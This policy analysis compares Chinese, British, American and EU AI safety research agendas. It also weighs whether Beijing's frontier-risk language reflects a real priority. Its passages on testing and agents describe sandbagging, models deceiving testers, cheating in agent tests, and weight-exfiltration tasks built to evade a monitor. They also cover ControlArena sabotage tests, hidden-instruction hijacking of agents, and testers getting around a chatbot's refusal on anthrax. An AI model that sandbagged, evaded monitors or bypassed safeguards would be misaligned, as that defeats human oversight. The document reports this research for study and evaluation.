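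The United States has a mandate and a list of publications, but no comparable research plan. The body in charge is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until an executive order renamed AI "super intelligence", and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the effects of the change at NASA. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. Because American official texts now use "super intelligence" for ordinary AI products, counting keywords is as misleading here as it is with *anquan*.

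The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, names four risks that developers must always assess: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

These documents do different jobs, so each needs a suitable Chinese counterpart:

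| Kind of document | Chinese example | Closest official Western counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary catalogue of risks and measures | TC260's framework | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 |
| Voluntary on paper, but tied to binding law | GB/T 45654-2025, on generative AI services | Safety chapter of the EU code |
| Model tests by state or state-backed bodies | Tests by CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tests by AISI and CAISSI |
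| Government research agenda for AI safety | No public equivalent | AISI's research agenda |

Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States would. TC260's framework looks vague next to AISI's agenda because TC260 writes mainly for companies and regulators, while AISI writes mainly for researchers.

Comparing TC260's framework with an American company's safety document is even more misleading. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are the EU code's four risks, so the list partly reflects European law and may not match OpenAI's own order of concern. The document has no main section on employment or on foreign governments cutting off supplies, but a company can do little about either. Its difference from TC260's framework on jobs therefore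 reflects the difference between a company and a state, and isn't evidence that China cares about jobs and America does not. The framework for open-weight models that Zhipu and Concordia AI published in November 2026 is a better match for OpenAI's document.

Two international documents help show which agenda is unusual on a given point. The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 came out of a meeting of about 100 researchers from 11 countries. It divides technical safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University helped organise it, so it is not purely Western. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It summarises evidence and does not set research priorities for any government.

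### Ten directions side by side

The Chinese column combines TC260's framework with standards and tests from other state or state-backed bodies.

| Direction | China | Britain | United States | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Asks for accurate explanations and more research | Supports work on detecting deception | Not in CAISSI's mandate | Evaluators need suitable access, which can include a model's internals |
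| Alignment and oversight of stronger models | Asks for reliable alignment; no method for stronger models | Detailed theory and experiments, with a dedicated fund | Not in the mandate | Developers must assess loss of control |
| Dangerous-capability tests | State-backed laboratories run some | AISI tests models before and after release | CAISSI tests under voluntary agreements | Developers must test |
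| Cyber misuse | New heading in version 3.0; CAICT tests coding models | More than 80 automated tests by 2025 | A main subject of testing | Developers must assess it |
| CBRN | Asks for data exclusion; no dedicated test in finished standards | AISI tests, but withholds details | The mandate names biosecurity and chemical weapons | Developers must assess it |
| Agents | Long appendix; mandatory standard on the way | Tests of whether agents can evade control | Voluntary practices for incidents | Covered where they add to the four risks |
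| Embodied AI | Own heading in version 3.0 | No heading | Not in the mandate | Not a named risk |
| Content control | Detailed tests, starting with political content | Research on manipulation | Opposes "censorship"; checks rivals' models for foreign influence | Manipulation only |
| Open-weight models | Warns of inherited flaws; sets out prohibited uses | Research on safeguards that survive release | Tests Chinese open-weight models | The most capable ones are covered |
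| Employment | A named risk since version 2.0 | Research on adoption and economic effects | Not in the mandate | Not one of the four risks |

### Interpretability

TC260 asks developers to explain accurately how a system reached its result. AISI uses interpretability for narrower tasks, such as checking whether a model is "sandbagging" (deliberately doing worse on a test than it could), and does not give it an area of its own.

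One method is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity. Researchers record the activity while the model makes statements they know to be true or false, and fit the formula to tell the two apart. They then apply it when the model says it cannot do a task. If the probe indicates a false statement, testers have a reason to check the claim again. AISI plans to compare such probes with methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, because it expects each to work better in some situations.

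Another problem on AISI's agenda is finding the circumstances in which a model would behave maliciously, which AISI notes would not require decoding the whole network. This makes AISI's version easier to score than TC260's, because researchers can check whether a probe catches planted lies. TC260's version would be more useful to a bank customer who wants to know why a model refused a loan, but nobody can yet achieve it for large models.

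Both countries fund some of this work. In China, the clearest public funding call is the science foundation's programme on interpretable AI, but most of the programme's topics concern AI for science and engineering.

### Alignment and oversight of stronger models

The Chinese and British texts differ most on the goal of AISI's alignment team, which is to ensure that AI systems stay honest even when they become much more capable than people. The team starts from honesty because a system that hides information could also sabotage the safety research that people ask it to do.

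The team's main example is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The judge may not be able to solve the problem alone but can follow the dispute, and the team hopes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. AISI's agenda also describes the main obstacle, called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater may be able to build a misleading argument quickly, in "polynomial time", while an honest one would need "exponential time" to refute it. For example, if building a 50-step argument took 50² operations and refuting it took 2⁵⁰, the dishonest debater would need 2,500 operations and the honest one over a million billion.

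AISI wants to combine such protocols with "asymptotic guarantees". These are proofs that a system will have some property, such as honesty, if its training has converged, or settled on the behaviour it rewards. The proofs do not show that training will converge. A model might never try the behaviour that would have earned the highest reward, so AISI also wants ways to guarantee enough exploration. Some of the methods work only on average, so a single dishonest answer could still do great harm where the stakes are high.

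Version 3.0 of TC260's framework warns that models may not internalise safety rules and may deceive testers, which is part of the same problem. Its preface adds that AI may improve itself faster than people can follow. Neither passage covers how people should judge work that is too difficult for them to check. The Singapore Consensus includes this question, so TC260's list is unusual in omitting it, as is CAISSI's mandate, which does not mention alignment at all. The EU code requires developers to assess loss of control but does not specify how to prevent it in models more capable than their overseers.

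Britain's AISI funds research on its priorities through the Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with £15 million. AISI's *Our priority research areas* invites projects on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and how to design systems that do not try. AISI also runs a £5 million programme with grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, but its scope is broader and covers misuse and the protection of critical systems.

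The Chinese programme on interpretable AI planned to award 22–30 million yuan (roughly £2–3 million) in its 2026 round. Britain has a visible budget for alignment and China does not, but it is unclear which country spends more, because the topics and sums of China's national AI programme are not public and both countries pay for safety research through general grants.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

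AISI tests for a dangerous ability by breaking it down into smaller ones. It has 50 tasks for self-replication. In one, an AI system has to copy a model's weights out while doing a legitimate job, without alerting another model that monitors it. AISI borrows part of the method from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers start from an accident and work back through every fault that could contribute to it. Shanghai AI Laboratory also divides self-replication into stages, so researchers in the two countries already approach this risk similarly.

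AISI also plans tests for three kinds of sandbagging. A model might perform worse when it recognises a test, behave well until a date after testing is expected to end, or misbehave so rarely that testers miss it. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs and testers run it 500 times, they have about a 5% chance of seeing it. Version 3.0 cites reports of the first kind but does not mention the other two in its account of unexpected behaviour.

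Testing in the United States depends on agreements with companies. In May 2026 NIST's centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The centre's own page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, limits these evaluations to "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The page does not list deception or loss of control, though the centre has published research on models that cheat in agent tests.

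The centre's budget seems small. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by the vendor Granted AI, puts the centre's share of NIST's AI funding for the 2026 fiscal year at $10 million. That is weak evidence, and the post also describes $55 million as the centre's own.

The EU code instead requires developers to test their own models, usually with independent evaluators as well, and to define levels of risk by what a model can do. The first commitment asks for a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which the code defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology" (quoted in a model framework hosted by METR, 2025). The requirement therefore becomes stricter as research improves. China's standard for generative AI services has fixed pass marks, which are easier for inspectors to apply but give a company little reason to look for a better test.

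Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one. The two test reports from Shanghai cover more subjects than CAISSI's mandate, so the lag probably has more to do with access to unreleased models than with the choice of risks.

### Cyber misuse and weapons

All four agendas treat cyber misuse as a serious risk and lead to testing. They differ mainly in what the tests measure. By May 2025 AISI had more than 80 automated cyber tests. It also had specialists in AI and hacking work with a model to find the most it could do, which automated tests often miss. Its plans included simulated company networks and the control systems of industrial plants.

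AISI also planned experiments on "uplift", meaning how much more people can do with a model than without it. One group of people with little training gets an AI model, another gets only the internet, and both try the same tasks. NIST has since opened a consultation on how to run such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comments until 22 February 2027.

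CAICT's tests of coding models lack a comparison group. CAICT could add one without access to foreign models, so this is one of the easier gaps to close.

Chinese and Western agendas both treat AI-assisted weapons development as a danger, but they address it differently. TC260 asks developers to keep sensitive material out of training data, while the British and American institutes concentrate on whether finished models can help someone make weapons. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) gives a reporter's eyewitness account of four AISI experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When the model refused, they used their own algorithm to get around its safeguards.

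AISI's agenda leaves out its work on "dual-use science", which covers weapons-related misuse, and says that its full methods are too sensitive to publish. Chinese ministries could also be testing models for weapons risks in secret, and public documents can't rule this out, even though China's finished standards contain no dedicated weapons test.

AISI is also trying to improve data filtering, which TC260 has recommended since version 1.0. AISI wants methods that remove a narrow harmful ability without making the model worse at other things. A Chinese laboratory carrying out TC260's recommendation would need to solve the same problem, and the results would be useful to both countries.

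### Agents and robots

Chinese and British researchers study many of the same attacks on AI agents. China's TC260 warns about poisoned tools and false instructions in an agent's memory. The UK's AISI has offered the public rewards for hijacking an agent by hiding instructions in the data it reads. It also found that leading models acting as agents often complied with harmful requests even without any attempt to bypass their safeguards.

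TC260 and AISI differ more on where they expect an agent to do damage. TC260 writes mostly about agents that work for companies and consumers, and its controls are meant to keep them within their permissions. AISI's control team concentrates on agents inside AI companies, where a system might access its own weights or the code that trains its successor. The team built ControlArena, an open test environment that imitates an AI developer's computers. Researchers give an agent an ordinary programming job and a secret second task, such as stealing the weights or sabotaging safety research, and measure how often a monitoring system catches it.

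AISI's tests are harder on a monitor than most of TC260's measures imply, because the agent is trying to defeat it. A bank has more use for permission checks than for such tests, while a company that trains frontier models needs both. Chinese regulators could reasonably ask DeepSeek or Moonshot to run tests like AISI's without requiring them of every business that uses an agent.

American agencies have also approached the same subject through emergency response. In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling rogue agents, from preparation to reporting, as Townsend (2026) describes in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. TC260's emergency guide of September 2025 does not mention loss of control, but it came out before the break-ins of 2026, so a fair comparison would need an updated Chinese guide. NIST had held a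 workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing incident information and dividing duties between developers and users among the areas that need more work.

The Chinese documents put more emphasis on embodied AI than the Western ones do. Neither AISI's agenda nor CAISSI's mandate has a heading for robots, and neither of the two international lists makes them a main category. This is partly because different agencies handle different risks. The EU, for example, deals with dangerous robots mainly through its machinery rules, which the code for general-purpose models does not repeat. The omission therefore does not mean that European governments ignore the risk.

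However, a gap remains between the two kinds of rules. A machinery inspector can check whether a robot arm stops when someone touches it, but may not know how to test the language model that gives it instructions. TC260 covers both problems in one document, which makes it easier for a researcher to see that a model's hallucination can cause an injury.

### Content control

China's largest set of required tests concerns what models say. The first group of risks in GB/T 45654-2025, violations of "core socialist values", has no equivalent in any Western agenda. AISI studies whether AI can manipulate or deceive people, and the EU code requires developers to assess harmful manipulation, but neither involves testing whether a model's answers fit a government's political line.

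The Trump administration has defined its position partly by opposing content rules. When the Commerce Department gave the American institute its previous name in 2025, it complained about "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But the institute has a political interest in content, because its mandate includes checking "adversary" models for malign foreign influence. American testers may therefore ask a Chinese model some of the same political questions that Chinese testers do and mark the answers the opposite way.

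Chinese and Western agendas share some common ground. AISI found that most people it surveyed in Britain thought AI should disclose that it is not human. In June 2026, AISI released a test of whether models do so when asked, in five languages and in text and speech. China is writing a mandatory standard for human-like chatbots, and its drafters could use such a test whatever their views on political speech.

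### Open-weight models and employment

AISI and TC260 both recognize that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. AISI responds with research into protections that might survive this, such as filtering the training data or making a model forget dangerous knowledge, but acknowledges that it does not know whether feasible solutions exist. Version 2.0 of TC260's framework called for better assessment of flaws that pass from one model to another, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying as an answer to misuse. The prohibited acts in version 3.0 are more concrete, but they are rules for users and do not give researchers a new technical goal.

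The United States approaches AI safety research mainly through competition with China. NIST lists evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, all from Chinese companies. CAISI's mandate also includes studying how widely foreign models are adopted and whether they contain backdoors. TC260 is also concerned about backdoors, particularly in open-source components, so both governments are developing tests for backdoors they suspect in each other's supply chains.

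TC260 and some Western agendas cover employment, but the agendas of CAISSI and the companies do not. The International AI Safety Report covers effects on the labour market. AISI's agenda includes threats to economic stability from changes in work, and AISI plans to track how businesses and individuals use AI through data, interviews and field observation. TC260 states the risk more forcefully but proposes no way to measure it. The British plan is therefore more useful to researchers, although in May 2025 it was still new and had no results to report.

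### Why the priorities differ

Legal requirements explain the gap on content and much of the gap on dangerous abilities. A Chinese company has to show good results on tests for banned content before it can offer a chatbot to the public, so it hires people to build question banks and filters. A company that signs the EU code has to assess whether its model could help with weapons or escape control, so it needs staff to do this. Both kinds of company do research on what an authority may ask to see. American companies also have legal duties, though not from CAISI. The framework hosted by METR marks the passages it takes from California's law on frontier AI.

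British ministers and the researchers they hired chose to fund alignment theory. The law doesn't explain this choice, because AISI works with companies by agreement and has no power to license models.

Many of China's leading AI companies publish their model weights, so thresholds of the kind in the Shanghai framework, under which a dangerous model stays unreleased, would constrain them more than a developer that can add a filter to its own servers. The Straits Times reports that the companies also promote open-weight models partly on safety grounds, because cybersecurity teams can inspect, modify and use them for defence. Both considerations favour TC260's approach of accepting open release and regulating what people do afterwards.

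The push for adoption explains less of the difference than it might seem to, because Western institutions also promote adoption. TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" in version 3.0's principles, and Sheehan and Singer found that China gave more weight to opportunities than to risks in both words and practice. But a presentation by NIST (2026) also lists spreading AI through the economy first among the American centre's focus areas. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, expects its joint work with the centre to help agencies adopt AI faster. Even AISI presents its research as a way to build the public trust that adoption needs.

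The push for AI adoption may still explain what the Chinese and American agendas have in common. A government that wants hospitals and offices to use AI next year will care much more about faults, hackers and reliable tests than about how to check the honesty of systems that do not exist yet. Britain also wants growth but has fewer leading AI companies to promote, which perhaps makes it easier to fund work on more distant problems.

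Access to models has the most direct effect on testing. AISI tests some models before release and can sometimes fine-tune closed models through special access, which helps it find abilities that an ordinary user would miss. It also shares methods with other governments. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* reports that the international network of institutes, which does not include China, has agreed on a list of practices for automated tests. American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model and examine it as closely as they like. Chinese testers studying the best American models generally have to work from the finished product's answers, and Chen Yixin's warnings about foreign AI products may make some state institutes reluctant to do even that.

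## Whether frontier-risk language reflects a real research priority

Chinese official texts now name the most severe AI risks quite clearly, and some state-backed researchers study them. Whether that makes frontier risk a priority depends on what a government must be willing to give up for something to count as one. There is no known public case of the Chinese government accepting slower AI development to reduce a frontier risk, although it has done so for other reasons.

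### Three strengths of priority

| Strength | What would show it | What people could mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Named | An official document describes the risk and asks for work on it | A phrase such as "safe and controllable", which may refer to censorship |
| Resourced | The work gets people, money, computing power or authority | An existing project with a new label |
| Preferred | Officials choose safety at a cost to growth, for example by delaying a model | A safety measure that costs almost nothing |

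It is fair to ask whether Chinese officials have ever put reducing a frontier risk ahead of growth. That is a demanding standard, but they meet it for other goals. They keep a chatbot off the market until it passes tests for banned content. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation from May 2026, Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the US National Security Council, gave another example. Chinese regulators have stopped AI companies from buying the Nvidia chips they want, because dependence on those chips would give Washington leverage. This presumably slows the companies down.

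### The argument that the priority is real

The argument has three premises:

1. The official language on frontier risk becomes more specific with each version of TC260's framework.
2. Technical standards follow the frameworks.
3. State-backed laboratories test models for these risks.

If all three are true, the argument goes, frontier risk is a real research priority and not just a theme for speeches.

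### Does more specific language mean more concern?

The wording has changed. TC260 described loss of control as a future scenario in 2024, but in 2026 it cited reported incidents. On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, gave an even stronger warning that a sudden surge in AI's abilities, an "intelligence explosion", might produce systems whose aims differ from what people expect and which endanger humanity. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment knows of no stronger statement about existential risk in a Chinese publication of such standing.

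However, the language has grown stronger mainly in non-binding texts. TC260's February 2024 document warned about deception, self-replication and weapons, but the standard developed from it dropped the warning. The people behind the stronger texts may not have a settled view either. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that he had asked people involved in version 2.0 what its new safety passages meant, and they replied that the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it. Some readers may take the *Qiushi* article as the journal's own view, and it does not call for slowing down.

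One can reply that a government starting to take a new risk seriously would probably act this way, issuing non-binding texts first and rules later. Specific statements are also harder to ignore than general ones. TC260 has now cited models that do worse on purpose when they recognise a test, so Chinese regulators have an official reason to doubt a reassuring test score.

The reply shows that the language is more than a slogan, but not that officials have decided how much the risk matters. In May 2026, Sheehan himself described Beijing as having raised safety as an issue without reaching a position on it. That description fits the texts better than the idea that officials are firmly concerned or only pretending to be.

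### Do standards follow on frontier risk?

TC260 has a good record of turning its framework into standards, which is one reason Sheehan and Singer treat version 2.0 as a possible preview of regulation. But those standards cover subjects such as labelling and risk grades. Among 16 recent standards, drafts and plans, only one is mainly about frontier risk, and work on it may not have started. Regulators can adopt only the parts of the framework that help with content control and ordinary security.

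Alex Colville of China Media Project raises a related objection, that China's generative AI standards are probably a fair guide to how the country understands the safety language in the AI Industry Alliance's December 2024 pledge. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge also had input into the standards, which put "core socialist values" at the top of their list of risks. This overlap supports the conclusion less strongly than Colville suggests, because companies have an obvious business reason to help write standards they must meet, and their engineers could still worry about biological weapons.

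The best reply to these objections is that frontier standards may come later. Sheehan described to ChinaTalk a sequence he calls "control, harness, govern". With the internet, the authorities first tightened censorship, from about 2012 to 2014, then promoted online business through the "Internet Plus" campaign, and later passed laws on cybersecurity and personal data and acted against monopolies. With AI, the control phase ran from 2021 to 2023, the AI Plus initiative belongs to the second phase, and the third is just beginning. On this account, the shortage of frontier standards in 2026 is weak evidence that there will be a shortage in 2029. Gewirtz likewise expects a broader wave of AI regulation, similar to the one that hit China's internet giants.

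The pattern suggests that more rules will come, but not necessarily on frontier risk. Sheehan's example of the new phase is the regulation of human-like chatbots, which deals with addiction and harm to minors. The mandatory standard on agents, which may require a working emergency stop, will be a better test of whether new rules address frontier risk.

### Whose priority do the laboratories' tests reflect?

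Testing models for self-replication or deception takes staff and computing power, so Shanghai AI Laboratory's work is evidence that resources back the language. Singer, Elmgren and Guest, writing in AI Frontiers, call the laboratory's 2025 framework and tests a significant step forward. They write that China had previously engaged little with risks such as strategic deception and the spread of CBRN weapons. They also consider Chinese work in this area far less developed than British and American work.

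A state-backed laboratory's research may not reflect the state's priorities. Its scientists may study deception because the problem is interesting or because foreign colleagues study it. In SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, divides the main agencies roughly into two camps. The Ministry of State Security and CAC want control, while MIIT and the state planning commission want rapid adoption. The people who work on frontier risk, including the Shanghai laboratory and some academics, form a smaller group with much less authority than either camp.

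Chinese companies also seem to do less frontier-risk testing than their American competitors. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that their testing is "nowhere near" the American level. He suggested that Chinese companies add few voluntary tests because they already have so many compulsory ones, while American companies, which had few legal duties until recently, put a lot of effort into voluntary tests. If this is right, the state's demand for content tests has crowded out some frontier research. However, some testing may not be public. SCSP cites a report that DeepSeek evaluates its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results.

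Frontier-risk research can reflect leaders' priorities even if they don't order every experiment. Shanghai AI Laboratory depends on state support, and it has published results that make Chinese models look unsafe. TC260 made the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chair of its working group on AI safety. The appointment is better evidence of a real priority than any single test, because it gives someone who takes frontier risk seriously a say in standards. But the group doesn't explicitly mention a frontier risk in any of its priorities for 2026.

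### What the three premises can prove

If all three premises are true, Chinese official bodies name frontier risk and at least one major state-backed laboratory devotes resources to it. This does not establish that anyone in government prefers safety to growth, because none of the premises involves a choice between the two. The argument needs a fourth premise, that officials have given up some growth for safety.

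The researchers whose work best supports the view that frontier-risk language reflects a real research priority are cautious about it. Sheehan and Singer thought only that China's detailed work on countermeasures might be giving "real weight to what has been predominantly symbolic rhetoric". Writing in AI Frontiers, Singer, Elmgren and Guest describe frontier safety as secondary to AI development and economic growth. They consider the truest test of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) to be whether it can help move China from talking about frontier risks to acting on them.

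These judgements have changed less than the official language has. In August 2024, before TC260 published version 1.0 of its framework, Sheehan (2024) found in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that safety had risen among Beijing's priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

### Four other explanations for the language

Officials might write about frontier risk for reasons that have little to do with research priorities. Four explanations are common, and they lead to somewhat different predictions.

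| Explanation | Where the language should be strongest | What should be scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Summits, UN speeches, English translations | Detailed instructions to Chinese companies |
| Regime security | Texts on political stability and information | Research on dangers with no political side |
| Borrowing from Western reports | Surveys of the field, soon after foreign publications | Chinese estimates of the harm to China |
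| Lobbying by a few experts | Committees and institutes where those experts sit | Money and rules from ministries where they do not |

#### Diplomacy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI, collected the most encouraging Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In January 2025, for example, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in Davos that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious but neglected danger. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button" on AI.

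MIRI uses the collection to argue that China is willing to coordinate with other countries. The collection is good evidence of that willingness but weak evidence that frontier risk is a research priority. The first seven of its 12 entries record official statements or agreements, all addressed to foreign governments or international audiences. The other five mostly give the views of Chinese experts. No entry records a research budget, an order to a ministry or a product that regulators held back.

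Official statements about frontier risk should change an analyst's view only slightly, because officials might well make them even if the concern were not real. For example, an analyst might initially think it equally likely that Beijing's concern is real and that it is only diplomatic. If the analyst puts the probability of a speech about human control at 90% if the concern is real and 80% if it is not, hearing the speech raises the probability that the concern is real from 50% to only 53%. An official order to delay a dangerous model might have a 20% probability if the concern is real and 1% if it is not, so one such order would raise the 50% to 95%. Twelve speeches would not have the same effect, because officials repeat each other's approved phrases and the speeches are therefore not independent evidence.

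Gewirtz's account of the Biden years, given to ChinaTalk, supports the diplomatic reading. Beijing first gave American proposals to discuss AI safety a "cold shoulder", then agreed once it saw that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that talking had little downside. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) noted that Xi Jinping's remarks at the White House about keeping AI "under human control" nearly matched what speakers had told the UN Security Council a day earlier. The remarks made Beijing look responsible during a visit in which Xi also wanted looser chip export controls.

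Diplomacy explains the speeches well, but it is a much weaker explanation for TC260's long appendix on managing agents, which few foreign diplomats will read. The motive for the *Qiushi* article is less clear. The journal's main readers are Party members, but the article came out three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, so its editors may have had both domestic and foreign readers in mind.

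#### Regime security

China Media Project argues that China's first priority in AI safety is political control. Colville adds that some Western lists of catastrophic AI risks include this kind of control, because AI could help authoritarian governments shape public opinion. On that view, advances in what China calls AI safety research could make the world more dangerous.

SCSP offers a milder version. According to Lee, the main Chinese debate is over control versus speed, whereas Americans debate safety versus speed. The Party's immediate worry is that the spread of AI could weaken its control over information, data and social order. Lee's best evidence is State Security Minister Chen Yixin's essay of September 2026, which put political security first and did not propose slowing development. Lee thinks frontier risk is present in Chinese policy but that other concerns come first. A politically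 sensitive answer from a model can endanger a Chinese developer's whole business today, so it is hard for the developer to prioritise a possible catastrophe in five years.

Confidence in state power may also reduce demand for safety research. Lily Kuo, in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), suggests that Beijing's answer to a rogue AI could be to pull the plug, shut down the internet and round up the people responsible. An official who believes this would work has little reason to fund research on hidden goals in neural networks. The belief is reasonable for a model on a known server in China, but much less so for an open-weight model, because copies abroad would keep running. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models.

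In ChinaTalk, Sheehan and Gewirtz disagreed about why Chinese officials have worried less than Americans about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Sheehan suggested, as a "half-baked" idea, that China does not see itself as the main target of foreign terrorists. Gewirtz rejected this, arguing that Xi's leadership plans obsessively for worst cases, and thought it more likely that officials doubted that AI adds much to what attackers can already do. If Gewirtz is right, a careful experiment showing that AI adds a lot could change Beijing's mind, but if Sheehan is right, it might only persuade officials that the danger is real and mostly threatens other countries.

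Regime security best explains China's binding rules on AI. It explains less of the research on models that hide their abilities or copy themselves, unless officials have concluded that such models also threaten the Party.

#### Borrowing from Western reports

Much of the specific language comes from abroad. CAICT's reports credit Anthropic, Apollo Research and others for their examples, and the incidents TC260 cites come from industry reports. Chinese readers also follow the wider debate. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined Chinese online coverage of four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. The summaries were often urgent and credible, though they tended to leave out the Party's control and rivalry with the United States.

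Because the framework borrows from foreign publications, its growing detail could reflect more detail in those publications, with no change in Beijing's level of concern. Borrowing does not make the concern insincere, since scientists everywhere rely on other people's results, but it may reduce Chinese research. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economic think tank, says in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) that Chinese AI companies see themselves as fast followers and expect to "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. That would save money as long as American companies publish methods that also work on Chinese models, but it would not protect against problems that first appear in Chinese models.

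China's history with climate change shows how a concern adopted from abroad can become a real priority. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) describes how Beijing long resisted binding commitments, while some Chinese commentators called climate policy a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold the country back. Then 12 government agencies spent four years studying what warming would do to China. Their report, published in 2006, found that warming already threatened ecosystems and food supplies. By 2011, clean technology had become a core part of the five-year plan.

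No comparable public study exists for AI. TC260 lists what could go wrong but does not estimate how much damage an AI-driven cyberattack or an escaped agent would do in China. Such an estimate would be a good sign that officials had started to see frontier risk as their own problem. The comparison is imperfect, however, because China also stood to gain export industries and less dependence on imported oil from clean energy, and safety research offers no reward of that size.

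#### Lobbying by a few experts

Sheehan told ChinaTalk that people within the Chinese system are working to "platform" AI safety, meaning to get their superiors to notice it. The founders of CnAISDA are an example. One of them, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told a commentator from *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, that safety should come first in the development of superintelligence. China Daily printed excerpts in *Superintelligence development* (2026) under the headline "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views were not necessarily its own.

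The headline shows that an expert can argue for caution in state media, but the note shows that readers should not take the argument as policy. Experts outside government have few other ways to apply pressure. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), Yaqiu Wang attributes how quiet China's public debate about AI is to "control, not consent". Without public campaigns or elections, a Chinese scientist who wants more safety research has to persuade officials more or less directly.

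The experts' own arguments may need work. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* found several leading scientists' views broadly reasonable but sometimes fuzzy, as if the scientists had never had to defend them in a hard argument.

Lobbying by concerned scientists explains the uneven evidence better than the other three explanations do. Frontier risk is prominent in texts these scientists help to write and laboratories they run, but it gets little attention in funding calls and finished standards. Lobbying doesn't rule out a real priority, though, because most research priorities start with a few insistent specialists. It is still unclear whether the ministries have taken up their concerns.

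### The rejected slowdown

Three events in the autumn of 2026 show how Chinese officials and one company behaved when they had something to decide.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would require cooperation with China. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good global governance. Chinese state media spoke of a "Cold War playbook". Also on 14 September, TC260 published version 3.0 of the framework, which includes a warning that AI may improve itself faster than people can control.

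Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. His comment seems to directly indicate that China would not accept slower growth.

Su's wording also points to the main problem with this test. Amodei's essay presented AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian countries, so Beijing could have been objecting to Amodei as much as to his argument. A pause would probably also have preserved an American lead. Some Chinese observers think Washington seeks shared limits when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries. A joint slowdown wasn't really on offer either,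 because Trump also opposed one. He wrote before his September summit with Xi that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

The rejection shows that China would not slow down on American terms. The foreign ministry could have shown a different attitude by proposing a slowdown on other terms, but it did not.

### The dialogue with the United States

Ten days after Guo's remarks, Xi visited the White House. The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the next exchange was due by November.

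Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that Washington expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day after meeting Xi, however, Trump said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". China's record of the meeting was short and added little, according to jacquesthibs.

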